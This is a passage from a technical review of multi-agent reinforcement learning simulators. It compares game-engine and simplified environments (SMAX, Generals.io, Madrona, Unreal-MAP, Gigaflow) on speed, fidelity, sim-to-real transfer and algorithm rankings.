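Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that SMAX and SMAC are different environments. They trained IPPO, MAPPO, QMIX and two simpler value-based methods on SMAX and compared the results with MAPPO's results on SMAC, which came from another group's code. They found "some similarity", but some maps are much harder in SMAX, such as 10 marines against 11, and others are much easier, such as three stalkers against five zealots.

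They don't explain either difference, but the rules narrow down the possible causes of the first. Marines are Terran, so the missing shields and regeneration don't affect them. The extra difficulty must come from something else, such as the new opponent, the ranges, the collision handling or the different training code. The opponent seems the most likely cause, since enemies that chase are harder to pull apart than enemies that walk to a fixed point.

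This comparison can't show whether SMAX ranks algorithms in the same order as SMAC, because only one algorithm has results in both. The group also reports no test of SMAX-trained policies in SMAC, which would have shown directly whether the skills carry over. Comparing raw scores doesn't help either, because a random policy on 27m_vs_30m collects about 10 of SMAC's 20 points through damage alone, while SMAX reserves half of its total for winning.

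For other games in the same library, the group made stricter checks.

| Original | Check on the JAX version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | 1,000 episodes with random actions | Every observation and reward agrees to within 0.0001 |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 10,000 recorded sequences of actions | Same states and scores |
| Overcooked | One policy plays both versions during training | Similar scores |
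| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Learning curves | Similar in character, but results not comparable |
| SMAC | MAPPO's results on SMAC | Similar on some maps, very different on others |

The Overcooked check covers only one kitchen layout and 10 episodes per test, but that is probably enough for a game with so few rules. In Hanabi, the group also ran networks trained on the original in the copy and got similar scores. IPPO agents trained in the copy averaged 23.95 points with two players, against 24.00 in the original.

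SMAX is therefore a new benchmark that resembles SMAC. A result on one does not reproduce or refute a result on the other, even when the maps have the same name.

### Generals.io, copied move for move

Generals.io is a browser game in which players spread armies over a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells and try to capture each other's base, called the general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a very fast JAX simulator that appears to reproduce the game exactly.

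On each turn, a player picks one of their cells and a direction, then moves either half of that cell's units or all but one. When armies meet, they cancel one for one, and the larger keeps the cell with whatever is left. Captured castles and the general produce a unit every other turn, and each ordinary owned cell gains one every 50 turns. Players see only their own cells and the cells around them, plus everyone's total land and army size.

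The simulator's predecessor was also a rebuild, which Straka and Schmid wrote in 2025 with NumPy, a Python library that runs on the main processor. The comparison between the two versions is unusually fair because both ran on the same computer with random moves, and the older version used all 64 processor threads. The older version peaked at 8,800 turns per second and the new one at 684,000, 78 times as fast.

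The new version was about 8 times faster than the old one when each ran a single game, and about 10 times faster with 64 games. The rest of the 78-fold speedup came from running up to 65,536 games together on the same processor. Moving to one Nvidia H200 card raised the speed to 42.8 million turns per second with 262,144 games. That is about 4,900 times the speed of the old version, but a factor of 63 comes from the change of hardware.

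Straka and colleagues tested the simulator's rules on 10,000 ranked games that people and bots had played on the public site. Each recording holds the starting map and every move. The site sends its game code to the browser so visitors can watch replays. The group ran this code on the recordings, saved the board after every turn, and played the same moves in the simulator. A game passed only if the simulator accepted every recorded move, matched the owner and number of units in every cell of the saved board after every turn, and ended the game as recorded.

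All 10,000 games passed, covering 3.9 million turns and 6.3 million moves, as did 1,000 free-for-all games and 1,000 two-against-two games. The only discrepancy was on the board after the final capture, where the site still adds that turn's new units but the simulator has already stopped. The group left out two weekends when the site ran special map features.

This would have caught very small mistakes. For example, when players move simultaneously, the game processes defensive moves first, attacks on a general last, and larger armies before smaller ones. A simulator with the wrong order would produce a different board within a few turns, and the error would then grow.

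To test what agents learn, the group also trained a policy in the simulator by self-play alone, with a reward for winning and no human games to imitate. It then let the policy play on the live site for two months from April 2026. The policy won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. It ran on a laptop and took about 32 milliseconds per decision, well within the half-second turn.

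The policy became the strongest player on the real server without any further training, whereas one that had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator would have struggled there. The result covers only two-player games, since the group has not yet trained agents for the team and free-for-all modes. For cooperative MARL, it is therefore evidence that the simulator is accurate, but nobody has yet tested whether teamwork learned in the simulator transfers to the real server.

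The training run also shows that once a simulator is fast enough, extra speed can make little difference. The run took seven days on four H200 cards and about 39,000 rounds, with 262,144 turns per card in each round. Each card therefore processed about 16,900 turns per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the simulator's top speed. Each round lasted more than 15 seconds. Simulating the turns took about a tenth of a second, and the policy network and its updates took the rest.

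The old simulator, at its top speed, would have needed 30 seconds per round for each card. Replacing it therefore made the run about three times faster if each card would have had its own 64-thread computer, or about nine times faster if all four would have shared one. These rough estimates are far below 4,900.

### Why StarCraft is harder to copy

Generals.io advances in turns and its board consists entirely of whole numbers, although people call both games real-time strategy games. Only the starting map is random, and the moves determine everything after that. Any cell where a copy differs from the original, given the same map and moves, is therefore evidence of a bug in the copy.

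StarCraft units can stand anywhere on a continuous map, push each other aside and act in a random order. If two versions of the game separate a pair of colliding marines slightly differently, one marine can come into range a tick earlier, fire first and survive, after which the two battles have little in common. Comparing states one by one soon becomes useless, so researchers have to compare averages over many battles.

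A game with continuous movement can still be copied accurately. The JAX version of MPE agrees with the original almost perfectly, because its physics is simple and its code is public. Multi-Agent MuJoCo has public code too, but its JAX counterpart uses a different physics engine, and Rutherford and colleagues warn against comparing results between the two. StarCraft II has complicated rules, and its developer, Blizzard, has not published the source code, so anyone who rebuilds it has to infer many details from play. By contrast, Straka and colleagues could run the real rules of Generals.io on their own computer.

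A game is harder to rebuild when its opponent must be copied too. In self-play, the learning policy is its own opponent, so a simulator of Generals.io needs only the rules. A faithful copy of SMAC would also need StarCraft's scripted enemy, including its weaknesses. Rutherford and colleagues chose to replace that enemy in SMAX, so SMAX differs from SMAC partly by design, not only because StarCraft is hard to copy.

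Games with short, discrete rules, which have been standard tests for decades, are natural candidates for exact copies. *Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt chess, Go, shogi, backgammon and more than a dozen other games in JAX. On the four games that could be compared directly, its versions ran at least 10 times faster than two popular Python libraries on one A100 GPU, and about 100 times faster on eight.

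### Hide-and-seek and Overcooked in Madrona

Hide-and-seek involves more physics than any of these games except Multi-Agent MuJoCo. In OpenAI's original version, which computes its physics in MuJoCo and its game rules in Python, teams of hiders and seekers learned to use boxes and ramps as tools. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game, along with Overcooked, to demonstrate the Madrona engine in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*.

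Madrona can run thousands of worlds at once because it stores objects in tables. All the boxes in all the worlds share one table, with columns for properties such as position and velocity and a label showing which world each row belongs to. A rule such as "add the velocity to the position" is a short function that the graphics card applies to thousands of rows at the same time. A test version that gave each world its own thread on the card was 42 times slower in hide-and-seek, partly because neighbouring threads did different things. It was also slower than the same code on the main processor.

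The rebuilt game has three hiders, two seekers, movable objects and a new floor plan in each episode. The agents receive a low-resolution depth scan of their surroundings and information about the other agents they can see. On one RTX 4090 card, Madrona simulated 1.9 million steps per second across 32,000 worlds, while OpenAI's version ran at 6,900 steps per second on a 32-thread processor.

Shacklett and colleagues estimate that the 115 billion steps that produced the original study's full sequence of strategies would take about a day and a half on that card. The first forts and ramps would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days for the original simulator on their processor. They project these times from simulation speed and report no results from agents that learned to hide or seek in the new version, so their work doesn't show whether the same strategies would emerge after the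 same number of steps.

There are reasons to doubt this projection. The group acknowledges notable differences in physics between the two versions. Madrona's website describes its physics as basic support for collision and contact, and says the engine is "probably not" suitable for contact-rich tasks. Some of the original strategies depend on contact. At one stage, seekers learn to jump from a ramp onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which may not work under different rules for friction and pushing. The projection also assumes that learning from so many worlds at once wastes no experience, although the group warns that large batches can waste it.

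Rebuilding Overcooked is much less risky, since it is a grid world with few rules. Madrona ran it at 40 million steps per second, about 4,100 times the speed of the Python original on the same computer. As with SMAX, the speed-up for a single training run was far smaller. Shacklett reports in *Madrona v0.1*, the engine's release announcement, that a colleague's training runs fell from over an hour to under a minute, a speed-up of about 60 times.

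### How much of the gain comes from leaving the engine

Two of these groups also timed their new code on a CPU, which shows how much of the speedup comes from better software and how much from the GPU. The figures are steps per second. The older versions used all CPU threads, 32 for the Madrona games and 64 for Generals.io.

| Game | Older version | Rebuild, same processor | Rebuild, graphics card |
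|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 6,900 | 160,000 | 1.9 million |
| Overcooked | 9,700 | 1.2 million | 40 million |
| Generals.io | 8,800 | 684,000 | 42.8 million |

In all three games, the new software contributed more to the speedup than the new hardware. Hide-and-seek ran 23 times faster on the same processor, and a further 12 times faster on the graphics card. The corresponding factors are about 120 and 33 for Overcooked, and 78 and 63 for Generals.io.

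The older versions of Overcooked and Generals.io had no game engine and were slow because of how they were written. Even in hide-and-seek, which used the MuJoCo physics engine, Shacklett and colleagues found that most of the time went to the surrounding Python code, which applied the game rules and assembled the agents' observations. A reader who compares only the first and last columns could easily blame a physics engine for delays caused by a few hundred lines of slow Python.

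The Overcooked row also helps show how much timing a single copy of an old simulator understates its speed. Rutherford and colleagues measured 1,900 steps per second for one copy, and Shacklett and colleagues got 9,700 from 32 processes on a different computer, so 32 copies gave only about five times the throughput of one. The JAX version of Overcooked, at 17 million steps per second, is about 8,900 times faster than the single copy but about 1,750 times faster than the 32 processes.

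This breakdown isn't available for SMAC, which does run on a commercial game, because Rutherford and colleagues timed SMAX only on a graphics card. With a single copy running, they measured 540 steps per second for SMAX and 83 for SMAC, which suggests that removing StarCraft II makes the simulation at least six times faster. The true factor is probably higher, because one small battle leaves most of the card idle.

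## Experiments on whether realism improves what agents learn

Realism makes a simulator slower, so it has to earn its cost through what agents can do after training. The argument that it does so rests on four premises:

- The target setting, where the agents will finally work, has features that simple simulators lack, such as stairs, crowds or slipping wheels.
- Agents must meet those features in training to cope with them later.
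- The engine reproduces the features well enough for the training to carry over.
- The gain exceeds what the same computing would buy in a faster simulator.

Added realism doesn't always improve what agents learn. A browser game such as Generals.io has no physical features to simulate, so an exact copy of its rules was enough. Agents may never need to train on a feature that another system handles, as when a robot's factory-built controller does the walking. An engine can also simulate a feature incorrectly, and agents can learn to exploit the error.

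The last premise is about a fixed budget. Let $P_s(n)$ be the agents' success in the target setting after $n$ steps of training in simulator $s$, $v_s$ the simulator's throughput and $T$ the available computing time. Realism pays only if

$$P_{rich}(v_{rich}\,T) > P_{simple}(v_{simple}\,T).$$

Many experiments use the same number of steps in both simulators, and so compare $P_{rich}(n)$ with $P_{simple}(n)$. This comparison does not account for the extra compute that realism requires.

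### Terrain that a board leaves out

The easiest premise to support is that game engines contain something that simpler simulators lack. Zhong and colleagues trained agents to find an object in two UnrealZoo scenes, a multi-level rooftop and an industrial area with narrow gaps between boxes. An agent could walk, turn, crouch or jump, and jumping twice in a row made it climb. It had 2,000 steps to get within three metres of the object and face it.

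The trained agents succeeded in 32% of episodes on the rooftop and 52% in the industrial area. Ten people using a keyboard succeeded in every episode, and on the rooftop they needed about a third as many steps as the agents. One agent learned to shorten its route by climbing a box and a wall, which it could not do in a flat grid world.

The UnrealZoo experiment shows that its scenes pose problems that most grid worlds don't. But each agent was tested in the scene where it trained, so the experiment didn't test whether that training helps elsewhere. Climbing in UnrealZoo only replays a stored movement, so a grid world with different heights and a "climb" action could pose much the same planning problem, though without the first-person view.

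### Following a person through unfamiliar scenes

Zhong and colleagues' tracking experiment comes closer to testing whether agents need to see complex scenes during training. The agent has to follow a walking person for 500 steps, ideally from 2.5 metres behind, and succeeds if it doesn't lose the person in that time.

The agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner studies recorded behaviour and never acts in the simulator itself. A scripted expert with access to exact positions produced the recordings, with deliberate disturbances added so that they also included mistakes and recoveries. The group made three datasets of 100,000 steps each:

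- The one-scene dataset came entirely from an abstract room with geometric shapes in random patterns.
- The two-scene dataset came half from that room and half from a supermarket.
- The eight-scene dataset had 12,500 steps from each of eight scenes, one of which was the abstract room.

The group then tested each policy for 50 episodes in each of 16 scenes that were in none of the datasets. Averaging the published results for the four scenes of each type gives these success rates:

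| Test scenes | Trained on 1 scene | Trained on 2 scenes | Trained on 8 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interiors | 60% | 63% | 63% |
| Palaces | 51% | 54% | 66% |
| Wild landscapes | 55% | 64% | 76% |
| Modern towns | 69% | 76% | 78% |
| All 16 | 59% | 64% | 71% |

The eight-scene policy beat the one-scene policy in 12 of the 16 scenes, tied in two and lost in two. With 800 test episodes per policy, chance variation between episodes alone would rarely produce a 12-point gap. However, the published table has only one score per dataset and scene, so it does not show how much the result would vary if the group repeated the training.

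The benefit is 21 points in wild landscapes but only three indoors. It also depends on the measure. Each step earns up to one point for keeping the person at the right distance and angle. The two-scene policy did best on this score, averaging 265 per episode against 242 for the eight-scene policy and 225 for the one-scene policy. So the eight-scene policy lost people less often than the two-scene policy but followed them less exactly.

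Zhong and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence for diversity, but it is much weaker evidence for realism, because the number of scenes and their realism rise together. Two further datasets, one from eight different abstract rooms and one from a single artist-made scene, would separate the effects of diversity and realism. If eight abstract rooms worked as well as the mixed set, the gain would come from variety, which simple simulators can generate easily. The policies also saw the scenes as segmentation masks, so the improvement can't come from lighting or textures. The scenes differed in the shape of their spaces and the obstacles in them.

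The 16 test scenes run in the same engine as the training scenes and move characters the same way. One of two smaller checks outside that engine used a suburban scene in ThreeDWorld, a simulator built on Unity. The one-scene policy succeeded in 65% of episodes there and the eight-scene policy in 80%, which suggests that the advantage of training in eight scenes isn't specific to Unreal.

The other check used a real wheeled robot, which followed a person along an S-shaped path in an open area with distractions. Both policies succeeded in all five trials. That result is compatible with any true success rate above about 48%, so it doesn't show that the two are equal, but it does show that a policy trained only among geometric shapes could follow a real person. On finer measures, the eight-scene policy kept the person's outline closer to its starting position, while the one-scene policy kept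 the person nearer the centre of the picture.

All of this concerns a single tracker, so it doesn't show whether varied scenes help a team.

### Crowds, bodies and reaction time

Zhong and colleagues also changed one feature of the task at a time, which gives some idea of how much each one matters. In four of the test scenes, they added people who wander at random as distractors. The eight-scene policy succeeded in 76% of episodes with no distractors, 68% with four and 56% with ten.

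The 76% figure is doubtful, because the group's scene-by-scene results for the same policy in the same four scenes without distractors average 67%. If 67% is correct, four distractors did not hurt performance, and the drop came only when there were more than four. The figures for four and ten distractors match the scene-by-scene results.

Those results also show that varied training helps more in a crowd. Without distractors, the eight-scene policy led the one-scene policy by six points in these four scenes. The lead was 18 points with four distractors (68% against 51%) and 16 with ten (56% against 40%). People block the view and the path much as obstacles do, so practice in cluttered scenes may help with both. This is the paper's best evidence that simple training can look adequate until the test gets harder.

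When the group moved the policy from a human body to a robot dog, its success rate fell from 68% to 48% with four distractors and from 56% to 40% with ten. The policy had never trained with the dog's viewpoint or way of moving, both of which differ from the human body's.

Timing had a larger effect than any of these changes. When the group tested a policy in the abstract room where it had trained, success fell from 92% at 30 decisions per second to 34% at 3. A mismatch in reaction time alone can therefore lower success by 58 points, while the difference between training on one scene and on eight was 12 points. A designer can reproduce slow reactions in any simulator, including a grid world, by making agents act on old observations.

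### Fifteen runs with real vehicles

The assumption that the engine is accurate enough has to be tested outside simulation. Hu and colleagues ran a rare test of this kind with several learning agents. They set up a real version of their Navigation Game, in which drones try to hover over a landmark while ground vehicles chase them away or protect them. They then built a matching arena in Unreal-MAP, keeping every object in proportion and copying how the real vehicles move.

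The policies, trained only in simulation, succeeded in 94.1% of 512 simulated episodes and 14 of 15 real ones (93.3%). The group reports that the real and simulated paths generally agreed.

The two percentages look almost identical, but 93.3% of 15 is 14 successes and one failure. A 95% interval for a success rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ runs, by Wilson's method, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

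With 14 successes in 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 70% to 99%. A system with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in at least 14 of 15 trials about 8% of the time. The test therefore rules out a collapse in performance in the real world, but not a drop of 20 percentage points.

The longer version of the paper describes how the real runs worked, and these details narrow the result further. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects with external cameras, sent the position and speed of every vehicle and object to Unreal-MAP. The ground vehicles also sent their own camera views. Hu and colleagues used this data to update the simulated arena at every step. Unreal-MAP then computed what each agent should be able to see and passed that to the policies in the same form as in training. The chosen actions went back through the simulator to the vehicles.

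The simulator therefore stayed in the loop, and the policies never had to find a landmark or an opponent with a vehicle's own sensors. They didn't control motors either. Each vehicle received a target position or speed and steered towards it with PID control, a standard method that keeps correcting the remaining error. Hu and colleagues had copied the same control method into the simulation, which left little that could go wrong with the motion.

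The test supports the conclusion that the team's tactics still worked with real movement, real communication and small errors in both. A team that depends on precise timing could have failed here. But the group didn't train a second team in a simpler simulator for comparison. The vehicles in this game mostly approach, block and avoid each other without touching, so a particle world with the same speeds and turning limits might have produced an equally good team.

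### Robots that trained without physics

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies at two levels of realism and compared them on a real robot. Their four-legged robots had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and measurements of their own movement. The policy set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds once per second.

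In the realistic version, called dynamic, a walking controller turned each command into forces at the leg joints, and the Bullet physics engine simulated the legs and their contact with the floor 240 times per second. In the simple version, called kinematic, the simulator moved the robot straight to where the commanded speed would take it, or left the robot in place if the move would cause a collision. Both versions used the same detailed 3D scans of buildings, so the experiment varied the physics and kept the scenery constant, the reverse of the UnrealZoo experiment.

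The group used two simulators (Habitat and iGibson), three robot models and three random seeds. Training each policy took eight graphics cards three days. Policies trained in the kinematic version did better overall, even when tested with full physics, which was not used in their training. The smallest robot, the A1, had a success rate of 62.1% after kinematic training in iGibson and 24.2% after dynamic training.

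Dynamic policies also transferred badly between simulators. An A1 policy trained with physics in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there but 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use Bullet. Truong and colleagues conclude that the policies had overfitted to details of one simulator's physics, which counts against the premise that the engine reproduces real physics well enough.

The other cause was speed. In a longer comparison, the kinematic policies trained for 500 million steps in three days (about 1,900 steps per second), while the dynamic ones trained for 50 million steps in seven days (about 83 per second). The kinematic policies still outperformed the dynamic ones by 12 points under full physics. This is the most direct evidence available on the fixed-budget inequality, and it goes against realism.

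The group then ran the policies on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a furnished office lobby that was not in the training data. Each kind of policy had 15 runs, with three seeds on each of five routes.

| Training | Success in a simulated copy of the lobby | Success in the real lobby | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
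| Dynamic, iGibson | 20% | 67.7% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93.3% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |

Fifteen runs can't produce 67.7%, so that entry is probably 66.7%, or ten successes. By the same interval as before, the kinematic result is compatible with a true rate of 80% or more and the dynamic Habitat result with 20% to 64%, so the difference is real despite the small sample. The comparison with iGibson is less certain because the intervals overlap slightly.

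Ranking the two dynamic policies by their scores in the more physically detailed simulator would also have put them in the wrong order. The policy that scored 60% in the simulated lobby did worse in the real lobby than the policy that scored 20% in simulation.

Truong and colleagues then made the kinematic simulation slightly more realistic. They measured the difference between commanded and actual speed on the real Spot 6,000 times and added random errors of the same size. Success stayed at 100%, and a score for taking short routes rose from 83% to about 89%. Adding these errors takes little compute and models the one physical fact that matters to a policy that only chooses speeds.

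Several things limit how far the result generalizes. The real Spot walks with its manufacturer's controller, whose workings are secret, so the dynamic simulation could not have matched it. The dynamic policies might have done better on a robot with a known controller. The group says that its approach suits tasks with high-level actions, but not dexterous manipulation or learning to walk, which need accurate physics. Each robot was also alone in the building, so the experiment did not test interaction between agents.

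### A trillion steps of simplified traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, Apple's simulator for self-play driving, which puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians into one world. Each agent receives lists of numbers describing the nearby lanes, road edges, traffic lights and other road users, rather than camera images.

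The simulated world is deliberately plain, with eight synthetic maps containing 136 kilometres of road in total. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors the maps at random. Agents start at random places and drive to random goals. The traffic is unscripted, and training uses no recordings of human drivers.

One network of six million parameters controls every road user. For each agent, it receives a description of the agent's body and reward, both of which the simulator varies. One agent may have a strong penalty for running red lights and another almost none, so cautious and reckless drivers share the road. Agents can't see each other's goals or rewards. The simulator also adds noise to positions and movements and hides some objects. In effect, it uses its computing for varied behaviour and uncertainty, and very little for appearance or mechanics.

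Full training covered a trillion agent steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards. This would cost less than $8,000 at the group's stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres. A single Unreal-MAP run would need about a year and a half for as many agent steps at the speed Hu and colleagues measured for about 20 vehicles.

The group then tested the policy, without further training, in three simulators that other groups had built: CARLA, which runs on Unreal, and nuPlan and Waymax, which replay situations from real roads. It beat the best earlier system in each, although each of those systems had specialised in its benchmark. The CARLA result is the least surprising, because Gigaflow's training maps appear to be variants of CARLA's own. The other two use maps of real cities and data from real sensors, in which some objects are hidden and some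 traffic-light states are missing.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each of the policy's failures. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the group judged five avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others came from scripted cars that swerved into it or from scenarios that began with two road users already overlapping.

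The group classified its own policy's crashes, so it may have been generous. Still, nearly all the listed causes concern how other road users behave and where they start. None involves graphics, because the policy doesn't use them. A photorealistic simulator with badly scripted traffic would have the same faults.

This is strong evidence that a multi-agent policy can learn transferable skills in an abstract world, but every test was a simulation, so it doesn't show that the policy would succeed on real roads. The 3 million kilometres between incidents were measured in Gigaflow's own simulated traffic. Driving is also unusually well suited to abstraction, because cars should never touch, and lanes and boxes capture most of the information a driver needs to make decisions.

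### What later driving studies changed

Researchers who followed up on Gigaflow in 2026 mostly altered its maps, bodies and behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to get similar results with PufferDrive, an open simulator, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The models did not match Gigaflow's performance. Their training differed from Gigaflow's in several ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but the claim that plain self-play is enough still depends largely on one company's experiment.

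One suspected weakness of Gigaflow is how its road users move. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of them, from lorries to pedestrians, follow the same equations, those of a simplified two-axle vehicle. SHRED gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate equations, rewards and ways of choosing goals. *TerraZero* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that Gigaflow's maps are all synthetic.

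Realism can also come from local road layouts, which take almost no compute to simulate. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by letting it practise against copies of itself on that city's map, with no recordings of local drivers.

The most serious mismatch may be social. Agents that only ever meet copies of themselves can settle on any convention that works among themselves. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that this can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that don't suit people. For example, if two cars meet at a narrow gap, a rule that the faster one goes first works when both have learned it, but causes a crash when one driver is a person who expects the other to yield. Better images or physics wouldn't fix this, so the group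 instead adds a small amount of human driving data.

### Box-shaped cars and real photographs

Among 2026 studies, Gigapixel by Rowe and colleagues comes closest to testing visual fidelity with several learning agents. The group trained camera-based driving policies in a world of boxes and strips. All the cars in a scene ran the same network during training, so the network learned from traffic it had created. To produce training targets, the group copied the current state of the simulated scene and let a policy with numerical inputs drive on from there. The camera network learned to predict the paths this policy took.

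The group then adapted the network to real photographs. It kept the planning part unchanged and retrained the part that interprets images, using pairs of real pictures and their simplified versions. It tested the network in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that other researchers had reconstructed from real driving footage, and compared it with the same network architecture trained on recordings of human drivers. The figures are HUGSIM's overall driving score, where higher is better.

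| Difficulty | Human recordings | Human recordings and extra simulated data | Self-play among boxes, then adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 25.8 | 21.6 |
| Overall | 35.7 | 38.1 | 38.5 |

The self-play network does slightly better overall than the network trained only on human recordings, but clearly worse in the easy and extreme scenarios. For a simpler version of the network, which predicts a single path, the self-play lead is much larger, 33.2 to 20.7.

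Rowe and colleagues take this as support for their view that robust driving doesn't require photorealistic training. The result shows that a planner can learn among boxes and work with realistic pictures later. But real photographs were still necessary, and the group added them at the end, where using a few took little computation, instead of rendering realistic images at every training step. The experiment also compares self-play with imitation of people, but it includes no agents that learned by self-play in photorealistic scenes. Yin and colleagues explain that such agents would be hard to train because simulators built on game engines or reconstructed footage can't run nearly as many worlds at once as self-play needs.

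### Which mismatches matter, and the missing comparison

When the policy only picks a direction or a speed and something else carries it out, the evidence favours simple simulators with the right kinds of variation, most clearly in navigation and driving. Detailed leg physics made navigation worse, and simulated road users need to differ in behaviour more than in appearance. Simulators still need realistic versions of features that change the decision itself. A tracker needs practice in cluttered spaces, and any agent that has to react quickly needs to train with the delay it will have in use.

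Appearance matters to the part of a network that reads images, and researchers can often train that part separately. The rest of the network can then learn from simplified pictures, but only if they keep whatever the decision depends on. Drawing cars as boxes is enough for deciding whether to overtake, but an agent needs more detail to judge from a partner's posture whether the partner is about to let go of a table.

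The case for realism is probably strongest for tasks that involve physical contact, but these tasks also have the least multi-agent evidence. When two robots carry a table, each senses the other's movements through it, and a simulator that just moves the table when both choose the same action leaves this out. Truong and colleagues expect physics to be necessary for such work, and few robotics researchers would disagree. But none of these experiments compared teams trained on a contact task at two levels of physical fidelity by testing them on real machines.

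The same comparison is also missing for easier team tasks. Researchers would train one team in a simple version of a cooperative task and another in a game-engine version, using the same learning algorithm and equal computing time rather than equal numbers of training steps. They would then test both teams in a setting that neither had trained in, preferably a physical one. Varying images and physics separately would require four versions of the task instead of two.

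Hu and colleagues already have most of what they would need to test whether realism improves what agents learn. Their Navigation Game has a working physical arena, and their training software runs MPE as well as Unreal-MAP, so they could train a second team of agents on a particle version of the same game. Most of the added work would be physical test runs. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 runs per team, 13 times as many as the group made.

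## Algorithm rankings in engine tasks and in simpler benchmarks

Researchers usually develop MARL algorithms on simple benchmarks that need little compute and hope that the best ones will also do well on harder tasks. Grid-world results are a good guide to which method to use in a game engine only if algorithms rank in the same order in both. If they do, researchers can compare algorithms in grid worlds and use the engine only for the final training run.

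The most direct evidence comes from FurnMove, the television-carrying task with both a Unity version and a grid version. The same method performed better in both, though by a much smaller margin on the grid. This comparison covers only one task and two methods.

A full answer would need many tasks that exist in both forms. Researchers would train the same algorithms on each pair of tasks, with equal tuning effort, and compare the two orders. One way to do this is Kendall's rank correlation,

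$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of algorithms, $C$ is the number of pairs of algorithms that finish in the same order on both tasks, and $D$ is the number of pairs that swap. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment within one simulator using new random seeds, because two noisy runs of the same task can disagree too. None of the larger algorithm comparisons has this design, so the evidence consists of separate studies that share some algorithms.

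### Seven algorithms on 15 Unreal tasks

Hu and colleagues ran seven algorithms on their 15 Unreal-MAP tasks. Four are value-based (QMIX, WQMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX) and differ mainly in how they combine the agents' values into one team value. The other three are policy gradient methods. MAPPO updates all agents at once, while HAPPO and HATRPO update them one after another, which is meant to stop any update from making the team worse. The group trained each algorithm with at least five random seeds and measured its win rate over 512 test episodes after every 1,280 training episodes.

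| Kind of task | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams of mixed vehicles | MAPPO in general, QPLEX with five laser and five missile cars | QPLEX got worse as the mix of vehicles grew |
| Teams of 50 or 100 vehicles | MAPPO | HAPPO was unstable, and HATRPO could not run with 100 agents |
| Reward only for killing the monster | Value-based methods, above all QPLEX | Most methods at the hardest level |
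| Flag Capture against scripted teams | HATRPO | MAPPO |

Flag Capture also shows how much a ranking depends on the opponents. In an extra experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the scripted teams with one or two teams controlled by MAPPO. These are the average win rates between episodes 100,000 and 150,000:

| Algorithm | Against one MAPPO team | Against two MAPPO teams |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 50% | 78% |
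| HAPPO | 77% | 71% |
| HATRPO | 51% | 77% |
| QMIX | 1% | 77% |
| QTRAN | 78% | 13% |
| QPLEX | 97% | 87% |
| WQMIX | 76% | 10% |

The 77% for QMIX is probably a copying error. QMIX's last two entries against two teams match HATRPO's exactly, including the margins of error, and according to the group's text, QPLEX was the only value-based method that reached a high win rate there. Among the other six algorithms, adding a second MAPPO team reverses the order of 8 of the 15 pairs, so $\tau$ is about −0.07. The two rankings are essentially unrelated, even though the engine and the type of game are the same.

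Hu and colleagues do not offer these tasks as a benchmark. They used the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for every task, so better tuning could change the algorithm rankings.

### Rankings on simpler tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. These included foraging boards, particle worlds, five SMAC maps and a grid-world warehouse, where robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. The scores of MAPPO and QMIX, the two algorithms that appear in most later studies, differed greatly from task to task. Each row of the table has its own scale, and higher is better.

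| Task | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, smallest size, four robots | 49.4 | 0.3 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 board, four agents, three food items | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Particles, Tag | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| Particles, Spread | −133.5 | −126.6 |
| SMAC, map MMM2 | 17.8 | 18.4 |

MAPPO easily beat QMIX in the warehouse and on the larger foraging boards, QMIX won in two of the four particle tasks, and neither had a consistent lead on SMAC. On the foraging boards, MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO that learns only once from each batch of experience, usually did at least as well as MAPPO.

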